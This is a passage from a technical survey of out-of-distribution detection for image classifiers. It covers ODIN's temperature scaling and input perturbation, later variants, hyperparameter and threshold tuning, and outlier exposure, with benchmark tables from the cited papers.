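| Trained on | OOD images | DenseNet, MSP | DenseNet, ODIN | WRN-28-10, MSP | WRN-28-10, ODIN |
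|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 | 38.9 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8 | 7.5 | 45.6 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN scenes, resized | 37.2 | 6.3 | 40.6 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8 | 17.3 | 66.6 | 43.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2 | 44.3 | 79.2 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes, cropped | 69.4 | 17.6 | 74.0 | 39.6 |
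| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes, resized | 83.3 | 44.0 | 82.2 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN scenes, resized | 84.8 | 49.5 | 82.7 | 57.3 |

ODIN improved FPR95 in every row, but the DenseNet gained much more than the Wide ResNet. On cropped TinyImageNet, AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1% for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and only from 92.9% to 94.2% for the Wide ResNet. The Wide ResNet gained less even though it was the more accurate classifier, with a test error of 3.7% against the DenseNet's 4.8%.

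Cropped images were easier to detect than resized ones for the CIFAR-100 networks. This may be because a small crop shows only local detail, while a resized photograph keeps the layout of a whole scene, as CIFAR images do. By one statistical distance, CIFAR-100 was also farther from cropped TinyImageNet (0.41) than from the resized version (0.088), which fits this explanation.

The score also helps predict ordinary classification errors. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, when the threshold accepted 80% of the in-distribution images, the classifier was up to 98.5% accurate on the accepted images and about 82% accurate on the rest. An operator who sends flagged images to a person for review will therefore send some in-distribution images too, but the classifier is more likely than average to have misclassified these.

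*Learning ODIN* (Jevnisek and Avidan, 2022) also reports a clear gain over the MSP. On a 40-layer Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN's FPR95 averaged 35.3% across ten OOD datasets, compared with 56.8% for the MSP. The energy score also averaged 35.3%, without perturbing the image. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN did better than the energy score, with 57.2% compared with 62.7%.

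### How much comes from the perturbation

The main results combine temperature and perturbation, but another experiment by Liang and colleagues helps to separate their effects. They chose settings on one OOD dataset and tested them on the others. Tuning on cropped LSUN set the perturbation to zero for both CIFAR-10 networks, so those settings should show the effect of temperature alone. The settings tuned on cropped TinyImageNet include perturbation. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

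| Network | OOD images | MSP | Temperature alone | Temperature and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| DenseNet | LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| DenseNet | LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| WRN-28-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9 | 27.1 | 23.4 |
| WRN-28-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 45.6 | 32.9 | 25.5 |
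| WRN-28-10 | LSUN, resized | 35.0 | 25.6 | 18.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | LSUN, cropped | 35.0 | 21.8 | 28.1 |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement on these networks. It contributes 28.1 of the 30.4 points in the best-known result, the fall from 34.7% to 4.3%. Perturbation can still matter, though. On resized TinyImageNet, adding it to temperature scaling roughly halved the DenseNet's errors, from 14.9% to 7.5%.

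On cropped LSUN, the perturbation made both networks worse. The threshold always accepts 95% of in-distribution images, so the higher FPR95 means that the step raised the scores of some LSUN images relative to those of in-distribution images. For the CIFAR-100 networks, however, tuning on the same crops selected an ε of 0.0038, the largest value for any OOD dataset, so the benefit of the step depends on the combination of network and OOD data.

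Perturbation alone can greatly improve the detection of random noise. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, tuning on noise images selected T = 1, which means no temperature scaling, so the whole improvement came from perturbing the input. FPR95 fell from 88.3% to 0.5% on uniform noise and from 95.4% to 0.2% on Gaussian noise. These results are a poor guide to harder cases because noise looks nothing like a photograph.

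### Where ODIN helps little

FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, so a detector can improve there while getting worse at others. Liang and colleagues also reported AUPR-In, the area under the precision-recall curve with in-distribution images as the positive class. It covers both strict and lenient thresholds, and precision is the share of accepted images that are in-distribution. On the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 45.6% to 25.5%, but AUPR-In also fell, from 89.7% to 89.0%. On iSUN, AUPR-In fell from 91.7% to 91.2%.

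One plausible reason is that ODIN gave some OOD images very high scores, which lowers precision at strict thresholds. Liang and colleagues chose their settings to minimise FPR95, so the tuning did nothing to prevent this. A team that plans to accept only the highest-scoring images should measure performance at its own threshold.

ODIN also gains little on near-OOD images. The following results are FPR95 in percent, with AUROC in brackets. CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20 are the 80 training classes and 20 held-out classes from the CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier.

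| Network | In-distribution | OOD | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 (89.0) | 47.2 (89.8) |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 (76.1) | 81.4 (76.7) |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | 84.1 (76.6) | 81.1 (77.8) |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | 80.4 (79.2) | 78.3 (80.4) |

The CIFAR-80 DenseNet does better on cropped TinyImageNet, where ODIN lowered its FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7%. The held-out CIFAR classes are harder because they share visual features with the training classes. If an unfamiliar object activates the same features as a familiar one, its logits are likely to respond similarly to small pixel changes, so the gradient norm does little to separate the two. The CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20 pairs used T = 1, so their small gains came entirely from the perturbation.

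### Training a network to suit ODIN

Instead of relying on the gradient pattern to appear, Jevnisek and Avidan tried to build it into the network. Their method adds a term called the Gradient Quotient to the usual cross-entropy loss:

L = L_CE + λ · ‖∇_x S_y(x)‖₁ / Σ_{j≠y} ‖∇_x S_j(x)‖₁

y is the true class, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Training uses only in-distribution images, with no auxiliary outliers. ODIN then runs on the trained network as usual, so the method combines a change to training with a post-training detector.

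The stated aim is to make the true class's gradient large compared with the others. The printed formula does not clearly do that, since minimising the loss makes the quotient smaller. The quotient also stays the same if every gradient doubles, so it doesn't directly encourage a larger gradient norm. Because the class probabilities sum to one, their gradients sum to zero, so the quotient can never exceed 1. With two classes it is always 1, so the extra term has no effect.

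The paper's account of ODIN also differs from the original in two ways. It thresholds the change in the score, |S(x̃) − S(x)|, while ODIN thresholds S(x̃). Its formula for x̃ omits one of ODIN's two minus signs, so the step as written would lower the score.

The measured effect on CIFAR-10 was nevertheless close to the intended one. After training with the new loss, the gradient norms of in-distribution images spread towards larger values and their logit gaps increased, while the logit gaps of OOD images did not shift. The next table compares ODIN on networks trained without and with the Gradient Quotient, in percentages averaged over ten OOD datasets.

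| Trained on | Network | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Simplified ResNet | 90.5 → 91.9 | 36.6 → 30.2 | 92.2 → 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 89.1 → 93.6 | 27.8 → 25.1 | 95.3 → 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 89.0 → 89.1 | 35.3 → 27.6 | 95.2 → 95.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Simplified ResNet | 83.7 → 83.5 | 55.8 → 60.1 | 70.9 → 71.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 86.0 → 86.9 | 63.4 → 60.3 | 78.4 → 77.7 |
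| CIFAR-100 | ResNet34 | 84.5 → 82.0 | 59.8 → 58.2 | 78.4 → 78.3 |

The CIFAR-10 results favour the new loss, but the CIFAR-100 results are mixed. AUROC varied by less than 0.5 points as λ, the weight of the new term, went from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹. Jevnisek and Avidan present this as robustness, but it also makes the cause of the gains less clear, since one would expect a hundred-thousand-fold change in the weight to matter. Repeated training runs would help show how much of the difference comes from the loss and how much from chance.

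They also fine-tuned a ResNet-18, already trained on ImageNet, for one epoch using only the Gradient Quotient. Thirty ImageNet classes served as in-distribution data. AUROC rose from 95.6% to 99.5% against iSUN and from 90.0% to 99.9% against CIFAR-10. Classification accuracy also rose, from 69.6% to 80.9%, so the fine-tuning changed much more than the gradient pattern. They also enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 to 254 pixels per side, and the resulting blur may have made the images easy to detect.

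### Larger images and two-class networks

The gradient measurements by Liang and colleagues and by Jevnisek and Avidan come from CIFAR-10 networks. For larger images, the evidence is mostly indirect because it compares whole detectors rather than gradient norms. In *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, Regmi (2024) tested ODIN on a network trained on a hundred ImageNet classes. ODIN's average AUROC over three OOD datasets was 87.3%, below the MSP's 88.8%. ODIN was slightly better on plant photographs from iNaturalist (95.4% against 94.9%) but worse on textures (80.9% against 83.5%).

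Those results don't show that the perturbation was at fault, because the energy score, which leaves the image unchanged, had an almost identical average of 87.2%. The high temperature or the logits themselves may explain ODIN's result instead.

Two-class networks give a cleaner test, because temperature cannot change their rankings. Regmi used two of them:

- The Waterbirds classifier separates water birds from land birds in pictures that combine a bird with a background. The OOD images are backgrounds without a bird.
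- The CelebA classifier separates people with grey hair from people with other hair. The OOD images show bald men.

Temperature scaling without perturbation left AUROC within 0.1 points of the MSP for both the Waterbirds and CelebA networks, as the theory predicts. ODIN, which also perturbs the input, raised AUROC from 77.2% to 84.9% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 82.5% to 71.2% on CelebA.

Even on Waterbirds, where there was a gain, ODIN flagged every in-distribution image at the threshold that caught 95% of the OOD images. This means at least about one in twenty OOD images scored as high as any in-distribution image. Rounding may have contributed, since many two-class softmax scores can tie at 1 when the temperature is low.

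Moving ODIN to larger images also requires care because the same ε can have a very different effect. The L1 norm adds up the size of the gradient over every colour value, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 of these, while a 224×224 image has 150,528. The gradient at each pixel may be smaller in a larger image, but there is no reason to expect this to exactly offset the larger number of values.

Classifier gradients in general may also add little information. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* reports that Igoe and colleagues (2022) consider most of the information in these gradients recoverable from the network's layer representations. This fits the ATS results in the previous section, where a temperature computed from the intermediate layers greatly improved detection without any gradient.

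### Perturbing only part of the image

Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, a later version of the 2024 paper, proposes a variant called i-ODIN. It applies the step only where the gradient is largest. Let M be a mask that equals 1 for the top p% of gradient magnitudes and 0 elsewhere. The perturbed image becomes

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T)) ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays value by value. The idea is that the largest gradients mark the parts of the image that matter most for recognising the class. To first order, the log score now rises by ε times the sum of |g_k| over the masked values alone.

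Regmi compared the two detectors using the OpenOOD benchmark, with the following AUROC results in percent.

| Trained on | Near-OOD, ODIN | Near-OOD, i-ODIN | Far-OOD, ODIN | Far-OOD, i-ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.87 | 87.92 | 87.96 | 90.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.90 | 81.10 | 79.28 | 79.69 |
| ImageNet-200 | 80.27 | 82.99 | 91.71 | 91.16 |
| ImageNet-1K | 74.75 | 76.53 | 89.47 | 89.64 |

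i-ODIN was better in seven of the eight comparisons, most clearly on CIFAR-10 and on near-OOD data. The averages hide some large differences between OOD datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, i-ODIN raised AUROC on photographs of house numbers from 74.5% to 81.6%, but lowered it on handwritten digits from 83.8% to 78.9%.

Choosing the right pixels may not have caused the improvement. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* reports that the best results came from perturbing only the single most significant colour-channel value. The 2024 paper instead describes the method as changing one colour channel of the image. Changing a whole channel could keep a substantial part of ODIN's gain, whereas changing one value out of thousands would have almost no effect on the score. In the invented dog example, the average gradient per colour value is about 0.65, so a step of 0.001 in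 one value with that gradient would raise U1 by about 0.00065, compared with 2 for the full step.

Several results suggest that i-ODIN's perturbation is close to no perturbation. On Waterbirds, its AUROC was 77.19%, the same as for temperature scaling alone. On the hundred ImageNet classes, its average was 88.81%, against 88.80% for the MSP. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, it was slightly below the MSP's 88.03%, so its large gain over ODIN mostly brought the detector back to the baseline.

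The standard OpenOOD setup puts ODIN at a disadvantage in this comparison because it allows only 0.0014 and 0.0028 as values of ε. Tuning turned the perturbation off for Liang and colleagues on cropped LSUN, but it cannot do so in this setup. If i-ODIN's step is as weak as these results suggest, its advantage is better evidence for including ε = 0 among the options than for selecting particular pixels.

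The ImageNet-1K results support the same conclusion. ODIN's far-OOD AUROC is 89.47%, well above the MSP's 85.23%, but i-ODIN reaches 89.64% with much less perturbation. Most of ODIN's gain probably comes from temperature scaling, so it is not good evidence that the gradient pattern found on CIFAR-10 also holds at ImageNet scale.

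## Choosing the temperature, perturbation size and threshold

ODIN has three settings: the temperature T, the step size ε and the threshold δ. T and ε determine how inputs rank, so they affect AUROC and FPR95, while δ only sets the cutoff in that ranking for rejecting an input. An engineer can set δ from in-distribution data alone. Choosing T and ε by their effect on detection requires outliers, and the results depend on where they come from.

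### ODIN's grid search

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each OOD dataset:

1. Hold out 1,000 random images from the OOD dataset.
2. Combine ten temperatures (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1000) with 21 evenly spaced values of ε from 0 to 0.004, which gives 210 settings.
3. Compute FPR95 on the held-out images for every setting.
4. Keep the setting with the lowest FPR95 and test it on the rest of the same dataset.

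Some of the values they report, such as 0.0005 and 0.0011 for the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, fall between the grid points, which are 0.0002 apart, so they must sometimes have searched more finely. They also varied the number of held-out images from 200 to 2,000 and found that FPR95 tended to stabilise above 1,000.

This procedure uses 1,000 examples of the unfamiliar images that will arrive later, which an operator rarely has. The search also chooses a separate setting for each OOD dataset. The Wide ResNet used ε = 0.0005 for cropped TinyImageNet and 0.0011 for the resized version, but a deployed detector has to use one setting for all images because the kind of image isn't known before scoring.

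### Does the tuning set matter?

Liang and colleagues say that the choice of OOD images for tuning "appears to be unimportant". *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* objects that ODIN's parameters are "tailored to each source of anomalies" and therefore treats its own results as not directly comparable with ODIN's. Both statements can be true, since parameters tuned on one source of anomalies might still work well on others.

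Liang and colleagues' cross-tuning experiment, which the previous section used to separate the effects of temperature and perturbation, tests the claim directly. The table averages its results for CIFAR-10 networks over five test sets of natural images: cropped and resized versions of TinyImageNet and of LSUN, plus iSUN. When the tuning images come from one of these sets, the average still includes that set but uses different images from it.

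| Tuning data | DenseNet, average FPR95 | WRN-28-10, average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (MSP) | 37.1 | 39.0 |
| Each test set's own images | 6.2 | 21.9 |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 7.3 | 23.5 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 7.3 | 24.2 |
| LSUN, resized | 7.3 | 23.4 |
| iSUN | 7.3 | 23.6 |
| Gaussian or uniform noise | 7.3 | 25.2 |
| LSUN, cropped | 10.5 | 27.3 |

On these networks, tailoring explains little of ODIN's advantage over the MSP, since even tuning on random noise kept most of the gain. The effect is larger on some individual test sets than on average. On resized TinyImageNet, the DenseNet had an FPR95 of 7.5% with six of the seven tuning sets but 14.9% after tuning on cropped LSUN. The six results are identical because tuning on each of those sets gave T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014, while tuning on cropped LSUN gave ε = 0. The DenseNet results therefore compare only two settings, which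 is weak evidence for a general claim.

The cross-tuning experiment also covers only CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, tuning the DenseNet on noise would have removed temperature scaling, although tuning on every set of natural images gave T = 1000. Similarly, for the DenseNet trained on 80 CIFAR-100 classes, tuning on the 20 held-out classes gave T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, which is close to the plain MSP, but tuning on cropped TinyImageNet gave T = 1000 and ε = 0.002. Liang and colleagues' claim therefore holds on average for their CIFAR-10 networks but is too broad as a general rule.

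Later detectors have the same problem. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that results varied enough between tuning sets to change the ranking of several recent detectors. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared detectors on 16 pairs of in-distribution and OOD datasets, with and without OOD samples for tuning. ODIN had a higher AUROC than the MSP on 14 pairs in both cases. With only a tenth of the in-distribution training data, ODIN beat the MSP on 13 pairs without OOD tuning and on all 16 with it. These counts suggest that ODIN can often beat the MSP without OOD tuning, though they don't show by how much.

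### Choosing ε from in-distribution images

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, remove the OOD data from the search. Their version of ODIN fixes T at 1000 and chooses ε as follows:

1. Take a validation set of in-distribution images, without their labels.
2. Perturb every image with each of six step sizes, which double from 0.0025 to 0.08.
3. Add up the detection scores of the perturbed images for each step size.
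4. Keep the ε with the largest total, and halve it if the coarse grid may have overshot the best value.

In symbols, with x̂ as the perturbed image,

ε* = argmax_ε Σ_{x ∈ validation set} S(x̂)

As described in the previous section, the step tends to raise in-distribution scores more than OOD scores, and the method relies on this difference. Hsu and colleagues therefore argue that a large increase for in-distribution images should be enough to separate the two groups.

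The formula's weakness is that it does not measure how the perturbation changes OOD scores. To first order, any small positive step raises the total in-distribution score, so the criterion cannot select ε = 0, even where the perturbation makes detection worse. It tends to select the largest step that still raises in-distribution scores, which may not be the step that best separates them from OOD scores.

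The results are mixed. The table gives FPR95 in percent for DenseNets. Hsu and colleagues took the results for ODIN with OOD tuning from an earlier paper that used the same architecture, and ran the other three methods themselves. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs. The last column gives results for a different classifier design, described below.

| Trained on | OOD images | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD data | ODIN, ε from in-distribution data | Learned divisor |
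|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 52.6 | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 43.7 | 3.8 | 40.8 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 77.7 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 76.3 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1 | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing ε without OOD data lost most of ODIN's gain, and AUROC fell below the MSP's on all five sets of TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN images. On CIFAR-100, the same method beat the OOD-tuned version on two of the three sets. Tuning on OOD data should find a setting at least as good if its grid contains one, so differences between the trained networks or the grids must account for part of the gap. Results also varied between training runs, and the 48.1% in the first row is an average of three runs with a standard deviation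 of 16 points.

*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) warns that using the same in-distribution images to tune and test a detector may overestimate its performance. Hsu and colleagues describe this overlap in their own procedure. The bias is probably small when the search chooses one of six step sizes, but testing on separate images would avoid it.

### Learning a divisor in place of a fixed temperature

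Hsu and colleagues also replace the fixed temperature with a quantity that the network learns. Each logit becomes a ratio:

f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

Here h_i(x) is a score for class i, such as the cosine similarity between the image's features and a learned vector for that class. The divisor g(x) is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the same features by an extra layer. Training applies the ordinary softmax and cross-entropy loss to the ratios h_i(x)/g(x), using only in-distribution data. For detection, the network drops the divisor and uses max_i h_i(x) as its score. Dropping g(x) doesn't change the predicted class, because it divides every class score equally.

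The design imitates a rule of conditional probability:

p(class | in-distribution, x) = p(class and in-distribution | x) / p(in-distribution | x)

Suppose an unfamiliar image has a 0.1 probability of being in-distribution and a 0.09 probability of being both in-distribution and a truck. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.9, so a classifier that treats every image as in-distribution gives "truck" 90% confidence. The numerator, 0.09, would be a much better detection score. Hsu and colleagues hope that h_i(x) will behave like the numerator and g(x) like the denominator, but they acknowledge that the structure doesn't guarantee this.

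The cosine version, combined with their choice of ε, had a lower FPR95 than either version of ODIN in every row of the table. It lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.9% for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet and from 95.2% to 95.0% for CIFAR-10. It also has to be applied during training, so a team that must keep its existing network can't use it.

Hsu and colleagues ran a harder test on DomainNet, a collection of larger images, training on photographs from 173 classes and using photographs from the other 172 as OOD data. AUROC was 75.1% for the MSP, 69.9% for ODIN with their choice of ε and 69.8% for the learned divisor. Unfamiliar classes that resemble familiar ones are still hard to detect when the tuning uses no OOD data.

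### Making validation outliers

Another approach keeps the original search but replaces the OOD test images with artificial outliers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* made most of its validation outliers by corrupting in-distribution images:

- **Noise:** images of random pixels, and familiar images with speckle noise.
- **Averages:** the pixel-by-pixel arithmetic or geometric mean of two images.
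- **Jigsaws:** an image cut into 16 equal patches and shuffled.
- **Colour changes:** images with shifted and reordered colour channels, or with some or all channels inverted.

The paper used these images to choose the weight of its outlier loss, but an engineer can tune ODIN the same way before seeing any real outlier. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) tuned ODIN on Gaussian and uniform noise, both kinds of average and jigsaws. It searched four temperatures (1, 10, 100 and 1000) and ODIN's 21 values of ε for the lowest FPR95.

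Tuning on artificial outliers introduces its own bias. A photograph of a dog with inverted colours still shows a dog, so the OpenOOD definition counts it as in-distribution. Tuning a detector to flag it may cause more false alarms on familiar objects in poor images. Using noise also requires choosing a noise level. Mondal and colleagues found that detection results varied significantly with this level, which earlier work apparently chose by hand.

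Tuning on adversarial examples is another option, which *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* considers more realistic than tuning on the OOD samples themselves. But these examples suit ODIN poorly, at least when they are made with one small step that lowers the true class's score. If the network still predicts that class, ODIN's own step pushes the image back in roughly the opposite direction. The search could then favour a small ε for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar objects.

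Mondal and colleagues instead simulate outliers with real images from the training classes:

1. Choose M classes at random, leave them out and train a new network on the others.
2. Treat the missing classes as OOD data for that network.
3. Repeat this with other random choices of M classes.
4. Find the detector settings that work best on average across all the networks, and apply them to the original network.

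They also choose M by testing several values on fresh samples. The text describes minimising a loss, but the printed formula for M maximises it, so anyone implementing the method should check the direction. The method consistently beat noise and adversarial examples for detectors with many parameters. For detectors with few parameters, all three performed comparably, so the extra training may not be worthwhile for tuning ODIN's two settings.

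Mondal and colleagues expect settings that work on these hard examples to also work on easier ones, but the conflicting settings for the 80-class DenseNet are a reason to doubt this.

### Using one fixed setting

The simplest alternative is to skip the search and use T = 1000 and ε = 0. With these values, ODIN had a lower FPR95 than the MSP on all seven OOD datasets for both of Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The cropped-LSUN row of the cross-tuning table gives the averages for this setting. It needs no outliers or gradients, and it avoids the risk of a harmful perturbation. T = 1 was better for the held-out CIFAR classes, but T = 1000 with ε = 0 is still a useful baseline, because the search is justified only if the tuned setting beats it on new data.

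### Setting the threshold

Setting δ requires only in-distribution images that the network did not see in training. Training images tend to get higher scores, so using them would set the threshold too high. To accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, the engineer computes the full detection score for each held-out image, sorts the scores and sets δ at the fifth percentile. With 2,000 images and no ties, δ is the 101st-lowest score, so the detector flags the 100 images below it and accepts the other 1,900.

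The share accepted in use will differ slightly from 95% because of sampling error. The standard error for n images is √(0.95 × 0.05 / n), which is about 0.5 percentage points for 2,000 images and 1.5 points for 200.

This threshold sets the false-alarm rate but doesn't determine how many outliers get through or what share of flagged images are really OOD. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images are OOD and FPR95 is 20%. The detector catches 80 of them but also flags 495 familiar images, so only about 14% of its alarms are correct. Papers that treat OOD as the positive class instead set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers, which an operator can't do without a representative sample of them.

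The engineer must recompute δ after any change to the scores:

- **Temperature:** scores at T = 1000 lie close to 1/N, so a threshold of 0.80 chosen at T = 1 would reject almost every input.
- **Step size:** perturbation raises the scores. The invented texture image from the previous section would fail a threshold of 5.5 on the mean logit gap before the step and pass it afterwards.
- **Weights:** retraining or fine-tuning changes the logits, and outlier exposure is no exception. If two networks share an old threshold, they may accept different shares of familiar images, which makes their false positive rates impossible to compare.

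### A tuning procedure

An engineer with no reliable sample of future outliers can combine these methods:

1. Divide the held-out in-distribution images into three parts, for tuning, setting the threshold and final testing.
2. Build several different sources of validation outliers, such as jigsaws, image averages and real images from unrelated classes. Keep them separate from the OOD test sets.
3. Measure the MSP and the fixed setting T = 1000, ε = 0 on every source.
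4. Search a small grid that includes T = 1 and ε = 0, and average FPR95 across the sources. If several settings are nearly equal, take the smallest ε. An FPR95 of 10% on 1,000 outliers has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so smaller differences are weak grounds for a choice.
5. Repeat the search with one source left out each time, and test the chosen setting on the missing source.
6. Fix T and ε, compute δ on the second part of the in-distribution data, and run the final test once with the same settings for every OOD dataset.

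Several signs suggest that the search has overfitted to its outliers:

- The best T or ε changes sharply when one source is left out.
- FPR95 is much lower on the tuning sources than on the missing one.
- The tuned setting loses to the MSP or to the fixed setting on new outliers.
- The best ε lies at or near the top of the grid. This can also mean that the grid is too narrow, so the engineer should extend it and check the result on another source.

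## Fine-tuning a classifier on auxiliary outliers

Outlier exposure (OE) uses outliers to change the network's weights, whereas tuning ODIN uses them only to choose two numbers. OE continues to train the classifier on labelled data while also training it to make near-uniform predictions on auxiliary outliers, which belong to none of its classes. The method works only if this low confidence extends to kinds of input that the auxiliary set did not contain.

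### The training objective

For a classifier with N classes, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* minimises

L = mean_(x,y) [−log p_y(x)] + λ · mean_x′ [H(U; p(x′))]

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on labelled examples (x, y). The second is an average over the auxiliary outliers x′, and λ sets its weight. H is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution U, which gives every class a probability of 1/N, to the network's prediction:

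H(U; p(x′)) = −(1/N) Σ_i log p_i(x′)

Suppose the auxiliary set includes the airplane on the runway, whose logits in the earlier example were (0, 0, 1, 6). The logarithms of its four probabilities are −6.01, −6.01, −5.01 and −0.01, so its outlier loss is 17.05/4, or 4.26. A flat prediction of 0.25 for every class has a loss of log 4, or 1.39, the lowest possible. With λ = 0.5, the confident prediction adds 2.13 to the total loss and the flat one adds 0.69.

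A little algebra connects this loss to the scores from earlier sections:

H(U; p(x′)) = ((N−1)/N) · U1(x′) − log MSP(x′)

For the parked airplane, this is 0.75 × 5.67 + 0.01, again 4.26. OE therefore reduces the mean logit gap of outliers, and a high-temperature softmax ranks inputs by this same gap.

The gradient of the outlier loss with respect to logit i is p_i − 1/N. For the airplane, that is 0.74 for truck and about −0.25 for each of the other classes, so a training step lowers the truck logit and raises the rest. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so the four gradients sum to zero and the loss does not directly raise or lower the average logit.

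### The original recipe

The procedure for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was as follows:

1. Train a 40-layer Wide ResNet on the labelled images for 100 epochs, starting from a learning rate of 0.1.
2. Take 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web, as the auxiliary set, and remove every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the whole network for 10 epochs on the combined loss, with λ = 0.5 and a learning rate that starts at 0.001 and decreases along a cosine curve.
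4. Score new images with the MSP.

An epoch here is one pass through the labelled images, so fine-tuning uses only about 1% of the auxiliary set. Limiting the set to 50,000 images made almost no difference to detection.

Places365 has 1.8 million photographs of scenes in 365 classes. A ResNet-18 already trained on those classes was fine-tuned for 5 epochs, with an initial learning rate of 0.0001. The outliers came from ImageNet-22K, a collection with about 22,000 classes, with the images in ImageNet-1K removed. Text classifiers were fine-tuned for 2 epochs with λ = 1, using sentences from Wikipedia articles as outliers.

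### What the first experiments found

The original paper reports averages over ten runs. It treats OOD as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Trained on | OOD test data | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, MSP after OE | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MSP after OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
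| CIFAR-10 | Average of eight sets | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of eight sets | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Places365 | Average of eight sets | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Places365 | Places69 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 61.5 | 63.1 |

The average improvements are large, but three of the eight sets in each average are artificial, two made of random noise and one of computer-generated blobs. Without them, the average FPR95 falls from 40.3% to 14.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 70.0% to 53.3% for CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 detector still wrongly flags more than half of familiar images.

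The last two rows of the table are near-OOD tests in which OE made almost no difference. Places69 contains 69 kinds of scene that are missing from Places365. The auxiliary images from ImageNet are mostly pictures of objects, so training on them probably helped the network distinguish objects from scenes but did little to help it distinguish new kinds of scene from known ones. CIFAR-10 poses a similar problem for a CIFAR-100 classifier, which has a class for pickup trucks but none for ordinary cars.

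OE also worked on text. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, it cut the false alarm rate when catching 90% of OOD texts from 42.4% to 4.9%, averaged over ten datasets.

### What makes an outlier useful

Artificial outliers helped much less than real ones in the original experiments. When the auxiliary set was training images with added noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. Images from a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic pictures, were not much better. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 32.3% for the plain network, 37.3% after training with generated images and 11.8% after further fine-tuning on real outliers.

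The variety of the outliers also matters. The paper exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured AUPR, the counterpart of AUPR-In with OOD as the positive class. AUPR was 59.2% without OE, 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and barely improved with more classes. With the Tiny Images as outliers, it was 90.5%.

This experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity, because each extra class normally adds another 500 images. A comparison at equal size is more convincing. All 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images gave an AUPR only slightly above 85%, while 50,000 images from the more varied Tiny Images performed almost as well as the full collection.

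The outliers need not resemble the OOD data that the detector will meet later. A classifier of house numbers, fine-tuned with ordinary photographs as outliers, became better at detecting emojis, with FPR95 falling from 11.4% to 0.3%. The outliers' resemblance to the training data matters more, because if they differ from it in some superficial way, the network can lower the loss by learning that difference alone. For this reason, preprocessing the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the classifier's own text improved detection significantly. Giving difficult outliers more weight improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly weakened detection of noise.

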